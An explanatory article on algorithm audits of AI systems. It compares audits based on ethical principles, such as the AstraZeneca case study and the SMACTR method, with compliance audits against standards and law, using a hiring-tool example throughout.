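# Algorithm audits: checking AI systems against company policy, industry standards and law, and the limits of such checks

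## What an algorithm audit is and what it compares a system with

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, in which an auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports the result. The criteria may come from the company's own policy, an industry standard or the law. Companies audit systems they build or buy, regulators audit companies, and academics and journalists audit products that affect the public. The systems range from simple scoring formulas to the large language models behind chatbots, and are used in hiring, mortgage lending, medicine and social media.

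Audits are in demand because a system's developer knows more about it than the business that buys it, and the business knows more than the people the system scores. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, gives the example of a supermarket that uses facial recognition to check shoppers' ages. The managers need to know that the system identifies young customers accurately and will not lead to a discrimination claim, and the shoppers want to know that it will treat them fairly. Neither group can tell by looking at the checkout, so a specialist examines the system and tells them what it does.

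People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of documents on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than half of the documents named no explicit auditor role. It also counted more than 28 auditing approaches, aimed at 33 different qualities. A company's claim that its system has been audited therefore means little unless the reader knows who examined what, and against which requirements.

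### The parts of an audit

ISO 9000:2015, an international vocabulary for quality management, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far the object meets the audit criteria (reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page). *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds two conditions. The auditor must examine a specific, identifiable target, and the work must serve accountability, meaning it must help somebody reach a judgement with consequences for the technology. Under this definition, a paper that tests fairness only on a hypothetical model trained by the researchers themselves is not an audit.

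Suppose a software company sells employers a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The company is the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. The auditor must not have built what it examines, although Birhane and colleagues accept a team from the same company if it works separately from the engineers. The object of the audit may be the ranking program or the company's procedure for testing it. The audit criteria are the requirements, such as a rule that changing only the name on an application must never change its rank. The evidence might include test results, design documents and interviews with staff.

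The auditor uses this evidence to form a conclusion, called the audit opinion. It can be positive, negative or qualified (positive apart from named exceptions). The last part is the reader, who may be a board member, an employer deciding whether to buy the tool, a regulator or a rejected applicant. These readers do not always get the same document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and that outsiders see a summary or a version with sensitive details removed.

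Criteria are the part of an audit most often missing. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance, which is the degree of confidence a conclusion gives to people who rely on it.

### Evaluations, impact assessments and inspections

Three related activities are often called audits. One is evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An engineer who feeds old applications through the hiring tool and finds that it ranks women lower on average has evaluated the tool but not audited it. In an audit, someone independent of the builders would compare her measurement with a requirement, such as a limit on the acceptable difference, and report whether the tool met it. Most audits contain evaluations,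 but without a criterion, readers can call the same measurement good or bad.

An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects, usually made by the system's owner. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to describe the risks to people before they begin high-risk processing of personal data. Canada's federal institutions must fill in a questionnaire on risks and safeguards before they put an automated decision system into production. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list both duties among legal audit requirements and treat the European one as a kind of internal audit. But impact assessments are better kept separate from audits, because an owner is not independent of its own system and, before launch, has no record of real use to examine. An auditor can still check the forecast. When the UK's data protection regulator, the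 Information Commissioner's Office, audited makers of AI recruitment tools, its tasks included checking that the companies had completed impact assessments and had covered the privacy risks in them (*AI tools in recruitment*, 2024).

A regulator's inspection differs from an audit in its legal force. Britain's competition authority can demand data and code from a business and compel people to attend interviews. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum also cites the Australian competition regulator, which inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions over the cheapest rates. An inspection can lead to enforcement, whereas an audit opinion has no binding effect unless a law or a contract attaches consequences to it. The distinction is not always clear, because a regulator can also work by consent. The ICO has regulatory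 powers, but it examined the recruitment companies with their agreement and gave them recommendations.

### What auditors examine

*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes a three-layered procedure that also works for simpler systems. A governance audit examines the organisation, a model audit examines the trained model, and an application audit examines the product that people use. In the hiring example, the governance auditor would ask who can stop a release and who deals with complaints. The model auditor would study how the program ranks a set of test applications. The application auditor would examine the whole product as recruiters use it, including its settings and the final human decision. This last layer is easy to neglect. The ICO found recruitment tools whose search function let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, the traits that discrimination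 law covers. An even-handed ranking model would not help an applicant whom the recruiter had already filtered out.

Auditors can also examine a model's training data. Gaps in that data are a warning sign, but Cen and Alur point out that developers can train many different models on the same data, so auditors cannot tell from the data alone how a particular model behaves. Other auditors start with the people affected. Birhane and colleagues give the example of a team led by Brown that ran workshops on child-welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families.

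For any of these objects, an auditor can study outcomes, process or both. An auditor of outcomes gives the system inputs and studies the outputs. An auditor of process studies how the organisation designs, tests and monitors its systems. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) finds that studying outcomes suits the search for unlawful discrimination and needs no cooperation from the company, while studying process can uncover causes, such as unrepresentative training data or inadequate testing. Each method can miss problems that the other would catch. A company may hold every review meeting its procedures require and still sell a hiring tool that ranks women lower. Another company's tool may rank men and women evenly this month, although nobody there would notice if an update changed that next month. Mökander wants auditors to combine the two methods, and the hiring example supports this, though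 a combined audit needs more access and more kinds of expertise.

*Auditing large language models* separates compliance audits, which compare a system with existing requirements, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. Risk audits fit the definition less well, because an auditor searching for unknown risks may have no criterion for a problem until she finds it. The paper defends risk audits of language models on the grounds that people use these models in so many ways and that no settled standards existed when it was published.

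### Where the criteria come from

A company's own policy is the most flexible source of audit criteria. An auditor can check a company against the principles it has published on fairness, safety or transparency. An audit against ethical principles is called ethics-based auditing, which in Mökander's account concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. The drug maker AstraZeneca, for instance, hired an outside auditor in 2021 to assess whether its use of AI in drug development matched its published ethics principles. A company can promise far more than any statute requires, but it can also word the promise so vaguely that no evidence could show a breach, and it can change the wording later.

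Law binds a company whether or not it agrees, but legislators often write in general terms. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires, among other things, human oversight and suitable data for systems it classes as high-risk. An auditor still has to know how much oversight is "effective" and which statistical properties make data "appropriate". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects industry standards to fill much of this gap by turning the requirements into practical steps, for example by naming the properties of data worth measuring. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, likewise says that technical standards define concrete ways to meet the Act's essential requirements.

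In Europe, some standards carry legal weight. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, manufacturers who rely on it automatically count as compliant with the corresponding law, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Other standards do not have this effect. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act warns, for example, that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires.

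*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes ethical, legal and technical audits as complementary and says they can be combined in a single audit. Combining them is reasonable as long as the auditor gives a separate verdict on each set of criteria, because a system can pass one and fail another.

### One hiring tool, three sets of criteria

Suppose first that the maker of the tool that ranks job applicants promises "fair" ranking. The auditor cannot begin until somebody defines "fair". One definition, demographic parity, requires the tool to favour each group at the same rate. Another, counterfactual fairness, requires that an applicant would have received the same rank if, for example, she had been a man. *Auditing large language models* warns that such definitions can exclude one another, so the choice between them is a moral one that no test can settle. For the first definition, the auditor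 needs rankings broken down by group. For the second, she needs at least pairs of applications that differ only in details such as the name, and an argument that these details are a good enough proxy for the trait itself. A pass means that the tool meets the definition the company chose, though applicants or a court might have chosen a different one.

The second set of criteria is ISO/IEC 42001, which IEC (2023), one of the two bodies behind it, describes as requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, meaning an organisation's arrangements for governing its AI. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that an organisation seeking certification must, among other duties, define its role towards each AI system and work out what interested parties need from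 that system. The auditor would therefore ask for the documented scope of the management system, risk assessments, records of decisions and evidence that managers acted on them. She might never look at how the tool ranked any applicant. A pass means that the company has an orderly way to notice and handle problems, but it does not show whether the tool ranks applicants fairly or lawfully. BSI, a British standards body that itself certifies organisations, tells prospective customers that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

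Thirdly, a discrimination law forbids employers to disadvantage applicants because of traits such as sex or ethnicity. To check a hiring tool against it, the auditor needs records from real hiring rounds, showing who applied, where the tool ranked them and whom the employer chose. She can summarise these in an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. An uneven result may still be lawful if the demands of the job justify it, so she also needs evidence about the job. Intent also matters under much of US law, and Cen and Alur note that an auditor cannot learn developers' reasoning from a trained model. A pass would mean that the auditor found no unlawful disadvantage for the groups in the records. It would not show whether the tool picks good workers or protects applicants' privacy.

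Gathering evidence for one set of criteria can even make a company fail another. To monitor bias, a company has to know the sex and ethnicity of its applicants. The ICO found that some recruitment tools guessed these traits from an application or just from a name, often without a lawful basis and without the candidate's knowledge. Companies using these tools risked breaking data protection law to monitor bias, yet the ICO judged the guesses too inaccurate to do that effectively. It also said that being more accurate than chance may not be enough to show that a tool is fair, depending on what is at stake and how far humans are involved. The ICO described its findings as a "snapshot in time". The same limit applies to all three verdicts above, because a company can update its tool soon after the audit.

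### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff examine the system, separately from the team that built it. They have the most access and can raise problems before release, but they answer to the organisation they are judging. In a commissioned audit, the auditee chooses and pays an outside body, and a contract usually settles what that body may examine. In an adversarial audit, outsiders examine the system without the company's invitation or help. In 2021, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to learn what TikTok's algorithm would recommend to them. Mökander writes that collaborative audits mainly aim to provide assurance and adversarial ones to expose harm, so each kind is likely to leave out different things.

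Authors label the same audits differently. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly audits by "independent auditors". Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform, while Cen and Alur call them external. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) uses "second-party" for any audit under contract to the company, but ISO 9000 reserves that term for audits by customers and others with an interest in the organisation. Knowing who chose and paid the auditor is more useful than knowing the label.

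Algorithm auditing developed partly from financial auditing, which took its modern form after the British Parliament in 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts. It also developed from social-science experiments on discrimination. In one that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, fictitious résumés drew more callbacks from employers under white-sounding names than under black-sounding ones.

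## The case for audits as feedback on ethical principles

Supporters of ethics-based auditing see an audit mainly as feedback on whether an organisation's AI systems, and the people who build them, follow the principles the organisation has adopted. The view's main advocates, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, developed it at the Oxford Internet Institute with several co-authors. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) summarises the view, and Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), explains it at length.

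### From principle to redesign

The argument begins with the claim that ethical principles are too abstract to guide design. An engineer choosing training data for a hiring tool, for example, learns little from the word "justice". *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued statements of principles, and *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) notes that these lists tend to converge on doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability. According to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), software practitioners generally know the principles but have trouble applying them, and the principles can conflict. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that published frameworks have made the design of AI more ethical, although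 it relies on a 2019 paper for this. It also cites surveys in which developers describe pressure to put performance and innovation first. This is a problem for the argument, because clearer principles would not relieve commercial pressure.

An audit turns each principle into questions about a real system. AstraZeneca, the drug maker whose 2021 audit Mökander and Floridi studied, promises that its AI will be explainable and transparent. In an internal document, the company divided this promise into smaller commitments, such as documenting algorithms appropriately and making assumptions clear. An auditor can pick one system and ask to see that documentation.

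The answers show specific places where practice departs from principle, such as when nobody can produce the documentation. In the last step, redesign, developers and managers change the system or the way they build systems, and auditors check the change in the next round. Mökander and Floridi argue that companies gain from doing this early, and cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix if engineers find it during testing rather than design. That estimate is for ordinary bugs and may not hold for ethical faults, since some of them appear only once the public uses the system.

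Mökander writes that the case for audits depends on three ideas: that regular and transparent procedures improve governance, that designers who look for risks early can prevent harm, and that auditors who work independently of those they audit judge more objectively. Even if all three are true, managers may ignore an audit's findings, so the claim that audits lead to change needs separate evidence.

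Mökander and Floridi describe ethics-based auditing as a way to reveal whatever values a system already embodies. They do not try to codify ethics, nor do they expect an audit to settle conflicts between values, such as the choice between rival definitions of fairness. They think an audit can, at most, help people reach an imperfect answer that they can defend in public.

They also call ethics-based auditing "a process, not a destination". An auditor should keep monitoring a system, because it can change after launch, and should compare it with the available alternatives. For example, a hiring tool with some bias may still be better than the recruiters it replaces. The auditor's main job is to make sure the company has asked itself the right questions. Mökander adds in his thesis that audits are most likely to reduce risks when auditor and company work together.

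### The staged internal audit of 2020

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published the best-known detailed method for such an audit in January 2020. They wanted a company's own staff to do the audit, because outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when a product may already have hurt people. The method is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. To illustrate it, they invented a software consultancy with five ethical principles and two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

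In the scoping stage, the auditors find out what the product is for and which principles apply to it. The product team supplies a statement of its ethical objectives and a list of the product's requirements. The auditors draw on outside experts and members of marginalised groups to write an ethical review of the intended use. They also write a social impact assessment that rates how severe the possible harms are. A bad screening tool, which could leave a child in danger or separate a family without cause, would do more severe harm than a bad photo booth, which would annoy or exclude customers.

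During mapping, the auditors list the people involved, describe the system and its development, and report on interviews with the engineers. The interviews should uncover value judgments that engineers may have treated as technical details, such as whether to tolerate more false alarms or more missed cases. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each failure. They note that the photo booth could exclude people with autism or people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common.

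In the artifact collection stage, the auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that the developers should already have written. The most important are the datasheet, which describes a dataset and how it was collected, and the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If these are missing, the auditors can write them or make the product team do so. The photo booth's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

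In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed and record the results. They also draw up a risk chart that combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. In the invented case, the smile detector puts the fairness principle at risk because it works less well for some under-represented groups, and privacy because it uses face data.

During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and write a plan with the engineers for fixing the problems. They then assemble a summary report and a design history file, from which a later reader could reconstruct the main decisions. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and switch the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on. It might delay or cancel the child abuse tool.

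The procedure doesn't define a passing result. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how similar a system's performance must be across groups, but say only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also admit that an internal audit can turn into reputation management. Because both clients are fictional, the paper shows that the method is coherent but not that it works under deadlines and commercial pressure.

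Much has been written about audits since 2020, most of it on how they ought to work. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed the field and found that audits remained poorly defined and that claims to have passed one were hard to verify. A 2024 review by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki covered 93 articles on ethics-based auditing, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025). But over 66% of the audits of whole AI systems covered by *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* were concepts or proposals. Internal audits have also acquired other purposes. *Can AI be Auditable?* lists quality assurance, compliance with outside regulations and protection of the company's reputation among their uses.

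Some newer proposals fill gaps that Raji and colleagues left, such as how a company should decide which systems to audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Ferentinos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing internal audit function that lists everything it could audit and plans its work according to risk. The proposal is for frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) deals with what happens after a finding. Under its six-stage process, developers can appeal against a finding, and a finding that identifies a problem has consequences until somebody fixes the problem. The paper also proposes that companies rotate auditors so that new people regularly check each team's work.

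### What happened at AstraZeneca

The AstraZeneca study is one of the few detailed accounts of a real ethics-based audit. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months, joining weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees, and its board had published its AI principles in November 2020. Each business area could govern AI in its own way as long as it respected the principles. The company provided guidance documents, an advisory service and a board that reviewed high-risk uses.

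In the last quarter of 2021, a professional services firm whose name is confidential reviewed how AstraZeneca governed AI as a whole and then looked more closely at selected projects. The auditors interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents. They did not inspect source code or datasets, or test any model's outputs, and one employee could not see what the audit had to do with AI. Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work.

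The first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods the industry had long used. AstraZeneca avoided the dispute by listing examples. A routine statistical test during data analysis is out of scope, but an automated test that helps assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial is in scope. The examples helped staff, but the company still had no inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business areas to choose projects for closer review. This weakens the audit considerably, because managers can choose well-run projects.

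Standards also varied across the company. Researchers who worked with patients and their data understood "risk" as harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Systems from outside suppliers were an even harder problem. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied that AstraZeneca had no access to it and that they would have to ask the external partner. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its principles only to systems it builds itself, it may outsource the risky projects.

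AstraZeneca took more than six months to write the principles and another year to spread them through the business. People in some parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document while the audit was under way, but the approaching audit had prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting from its purpose.

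The last difficulty was measuring results. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts discussed how to measure such things. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper written with AstraZeneca staff, concludes that performance measures here serve mainly to start debates that inform design, not to decide whether a system is "ethical". This approach suits a company that wants to improve but gives patients and regulators little assurance.

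The study shows that an audit can get people in a large company to ask concrete questions about abstract principles. It does not establish the last step of the feedback argument, that AI systems improve as a result, because Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the company's difficulties and did not measure effects on its systems. They also say that an audit without technical tests cannot support verifiable claims about the effects of systems that keep learning. AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the paper discloses and discusses as a limitation. Drug companies are used to regulation and careful records, so a young software company might find the same exercise much harder.

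*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) looks more directly at the step between an audit's findings and the redesign of a system. In the study, four e-commerce practitioners described how they would interpret, check and act on audit records. Their answers can suggest what a useful record should contain, but the sample is too small to show how often companies act on audit records.

### A failed test or a bad translation

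Suppose a hiring tool fails an audit for fairness. The auditor used a test that somebody had to derive from the principle of fairness. The tool may be unfair, but the test may also capture fairness badly, or the test data may differ from real applications. The auditor cannot tell from the result alone which of these is true.

Passing an audit can be misleading in the same way. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, describe a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' health risks. Its designers used spending on health care as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm was equally accurate about spending for Black and white patients, but it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending reflects need only among people who can get care. An auditor who took "fair" to mean "equally accurate about spending" would have passed the algorithm.

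Ratti and Graves raise two objections to audits based on principles. A company and its auditor may understand a principle such as respect for autonomy differently. Even if they agree, it is unclear what in an algorithm would prove that it embodies the principle. Ratti and Graves would start instead from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. An auditor would ask what a person must already have in order to benefit from the system. For example, the designers of a tool that selects diabetes patients for deliveries of healthy meals may have assumed that every patient owns a freezer and a microwave, which excludes people who are homeless.

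The internal audit that Ratti and Graves propose has four steps. Developers describe in detail how they built the tool. Software then searches this description for places where the developers relied on assumptions about users' circumstances. Auditors trained in ethics or social science study those places, then discuss possible changes with the developers. This makes the questions more concrete, although somebody still has to decide which capabilities matter and how much of each is enough. The meal-delivery audit is also imaginary. Ratti and Graves reject the use of bare principles as criteria, but their proposal doesn't refute the feedback argument, since its last step is redesign.

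Others think that critics ask too much of principles. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that principles were never meant to work as rules, and that each community has to turn them into standards and practices. Some evidence suggests that auditors get better at this with experience. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) draws on one organisation's audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, and its most developed categories are the ones the auditors had to make testable over repeated audits. The paper acknowledges that the taxonomy reflects the work they happened to do, which suggests that their tests will be weaker in sectors they have seldom audited.

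Advocates of feedback can therefore welcome even a disputed failure. The company must correct either the system or the test, and learns something either way. This reasoning suits an internal audit but does little for a rejected job applicant, who wants to know about the tool rather than the test. As a partial remedy, *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests that auditors state why they chose each measure and what they assumed about the link between their tests and real-world outcomes. Readers could then judge those choices and assumptions for themselves.

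### Principles that a company picks for itself

A company can fail an audit against its own principles if it has promised something definite. AstraZeneca states that humans oversee its AI systems, so an auditor who found one without human oversight would have found a breach. But the company also says that it will "endeavour to use" robust and inclusive datasets. The employee who could not see a partner's training data could not show that the data were inclusive, but AstraZeneca could still say that it had tried to use inclusive data.

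The company can also influence how the auditor reads its principles, which projects she sees and what the public learns. Mökander reports that the procedure used at AstraZeneca never became public because the firm that carried out the audit treated it as a trade secret. The published study also omits the auditor's overall verdict, so an outsider cannot tell whether AstraZeneca passed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites scholars' warnings that companies can offer an ethics statement in place of real accountability. Companies can use a narrow audit in the same way, a practice known as audit-washing.

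Mökander proposes punishing false claims while leaving companies free to choose their principles. He compares this with European food labels. Producers may sell food with or without meat, but they may not label one kind as the other. Likewise, a company that published misleading information about its AI would pay a fine, and an auditor that went along with it would lose its licence. The comparison works well for definite promises but badly for "fair", which, unlike "vegetarian", has no agreed meaning.

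### The limits that supporters themselves list

In 2021, Mökander and Floridi listed 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing. The table groups the constraints by type and adds replies from the pair or from Mökander's thesis.

| Type | Constraints | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about principles. Values conflict. The wider effects of complex systems are hard to quantify, and simple explanations lose information. | Bring the trade-offs into the open and reach decisions that the company can defend in public. |
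| Technical | AI systems can be opaque. Audits can expose private data. Step-by-step checks fit badly with fast, repeated software updates, and tests may not predict behaviour in real use. | Monitor systems throughout their use, and expect research to ease some of these problems. |
| Economic and social | Audits may burden some sectors or groups more than others, slow innovation or reinforce existing power. Companies may try to trick auditors. AI's effects on society make it hard to know when an audit is due. | Spread the burden fairly, reward companies that show good results and punish misleading claims. |
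| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who audits whom. Auditors may lack access or information. AI crosses national borders. | Let governments authorise independent agencies to conduct the audits, and keep the final power to impose sanctions. |

In his thesis, Mökander added several constraints, including the difficulty of defining an audit's scope, its cost, and employees' lack of interest. He had met all three at AstraZeneca, where developers were keener to build new systems than to document old ones or meet auditors. He also concluded that an ethics-based audit should follow a regular and public procedure, have a clear scope and criteria, include continuous monitoring, combine the study of processes with technical tests, and use outside auditors who answer to policymakers or an independent industry body. The AstraZeneca audit had an outside auditor, but its procedure was secret,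 its scope was hard to define, and it tested no systems. Mökander fears that researchers, presumably including himself, have "overstated the merits" of ethics-based auditing, and that weak audits may create a false sense of security.

The replies vary in strength. A company can start continuous monitoring on its own, and this addresses the problem that systems change after launch. The replies on money and institutions mostly depend on governments acting, so they defend a system of auditing that does not yet exist rather than the audits companies commission today. Even with licensed auditors and fines, a company would still choose its own principles, so a regulator could punish it for lying about how well it had met them but not for setting them too low.

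## The case for audits against fixed criteria set by standards and law

If a company chooses its own principles, it can pass its audit by promising little. Supporters of compliance audits want legislators or standards bodies to write the requirements instead, and take financial auditing as their model. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accountant checks them against rules that neither side wrote. A lender who has never met the managers or the accountant can then rely on the accountant's opinion. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, argue that AI audits should give strangers the same kind of assurance.

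An audit that outsiders can rely on needs criteria fixed in advance, qualified auditors, sufficient evidence and a formal opinion. AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions, which suited the managers who took part. But an employer deciding whether to buy a hiring tool wasn't part of its audit and can't ask what the auditor meant by "fair", so they need criteria they can read for themselves.

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion is reliable if different auditors would reach much the same conclusion from the same evidence. "The company calculated impact ratios from hiring records less than a year old" meets this test and "The tool treats applicants fairly" does not, although a rejected applicant would learn much more from the second.

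### Degrees of assurance and kinds of opinion

ISAE 3000 distinguishes two degrees of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states positively that the tool meets the criteria. Her confidence is high but not certain, because auditors work from samples and people can hide things. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and says only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the tool fails the criteria.

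Suppose a company reports impact ratios for its hiring tool. An auditor giving reasonable assurance might recalculate them from the original records and check that the records are complete. An auditor giving limited assurance might read the company's calculation, interview the person who did it and follow up any odd figures. Either auditor could publish a favourable report, so Lam and colleagues say a report should state its degree of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, for frontier AI developers.

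The auditor states her conclusion in an audit opinion, which is separate from the degree of assurance, a measure of how thoroughly she checked. Financial auditors choose among four opinions, depending on whether an error is "material", meaning large enough to influence the decisions of people who read the accounts.

| Opinion | Meaning in a financial audit | Possible meaning for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
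| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects. | The tool meets the criteria. |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair apart from a named problem. | The tool meets the criteria, except that the company did not analyse one group of applicants. |
| Adverse | Errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading. | The tool fails criteria on which the whole result depends. |
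| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. | The company would not hand over its hiring records. |

AI auditors have no agreed set of opinions to issue. The rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act define three outcomes, but Lam and colleagues found that other laws left the outcome open. They warn that even a simple pass or fail may be hard to interpret when readers have no shared idea of what to do with it. The disclaimer, which would tell the public that the auditor looked and could not reach a conclusion, seems especially worth borrowing because companies often restrict what AI auditors can see.

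### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues worked for BABL AI, a company that audits hiring tools, and turned its practice into a general method called the criterion audit. An independent outside auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria are conditions that the auditor can check from evidence, and the system must satisfy all of them. The criteria and at least part of the results must be public, and auditors must have standardised training and accreditation. The audited organisation may pay the auditor if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

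The first task is to turn a legal text into criteria. Lam and colleagues use the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits must at least calculate impact ratios. Before dividing one rate by another to get a ratio, the company must decide whether "selected" means invited to an interview or hired, which records to use, and which of the tool's settings to test. Different choices can produce different ratios.

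Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria. Eight require the company to state and defend these choices. For example, the company must explain why its definition of a positive outcome is appropriate. It must disclose which settings affect the results, and if it leaves out a very small group, it must still report that group's size and selection rate. Three more concern governance. Someone must be accountable for the risk of bias, have clear duties and influence over changes to the product, and have carried out those duties before the audit began. The last three require a risk assessment that considers bias from the standpoint of several affected groups.

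The governance and risk criteria are not in the law. Lam and colleagues added them because an auditor cannot tell whether a calculation is rigorous without knowing how the company came to do it that way. They give the example of a tool that displays candidates over several pages, so that recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, since a ratio that ignores page position could miss the bias.

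The additions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that the criteria are fixed. Another firm could derive eight criteria or thirty from the same law. Until a regulator or standards body adopts one list, an employer comparing two audited tools may be comparing two auditors' interpretations of the law. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for AI had been widely adopted when they wrote.

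The second task is to test the company's claims about itself. In Lam and colleagues' version of the method, the company tests its own tool and the auditor examines the evidence. She first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the tool works. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and she forms an initial view and asks for more documents if she needs them. Next she checks whether the evidence is true. She might read official message logs, or watch an employee rerun the bias calculation to see whether the figures match.

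Lam and colleagues prefer this arrangement partly because it is cheaper and partly because an auditor who tested the tool herself would have to judge her own testing. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. If a company has left a hiring round with poor results out of its data, for example, repeating the calculation will give the same flattering figure. The auditor therefore has to trace the records to their source as well as check the arithmetic.

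The auditor's last task is to form an opinion. She decides whether the evidence is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (relevant and trustworthy), and whether any errors are material. The company may check the draft for factual mistakes and important omissions. The auditor then publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and her formal opinion, and the tool receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

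The auditor still has to use judgement at this stage. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. The criteria also require a test of statistical significance, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times if the tool selected men and women at the same rate. The tool still does not fail automatically. The company must justify the disadvantage whenever the ratio is below 0.8, and the auditor decides whether the justification is good enough.

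BABL AI has sold audits of this kind since 2022, and Lam and colleagues disclose a business interest in the spread of such audits. They explain the method in unusual detail but do not report how many tools passed or how often two auditors agreed. Their paper shows that an auditor can derive workable criteria from a law, but testing whether the resulting opinions are reliable would require different firms to audit the same tool.

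### Making audits compulsory and auditors answerable

A careful method does little good if a company can hire a less careful auditor. *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives the example of HireVue, which sells AI for assessing job candidates. HireVue hired the audit firm ORCAA, which found that one of HireVue's assessments met a legal standard for non-discrimination. But ORCAA had not evaluated the models most likely to be biased or analysed the data behind the recommendations. A non-disclosure agreement then kept ORCAA from answering critics who called the narrow audit misleading.

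Farley and Lansang conclude that governments should require audits of at least some AI systems, by certified professionals who follow set standards under public oversight. The auditors would examine a system's data and model, and how the company uses the system. In one of their invented cases, an insurer advertises "the fairest rates possible" but keeps giving higher quotes to customers in some parts of town. The auditor traces the problem to old data from when those areas had many young drivers and more accidents. She draws up a plan to fix it, and later audits check that the insurer has complied.

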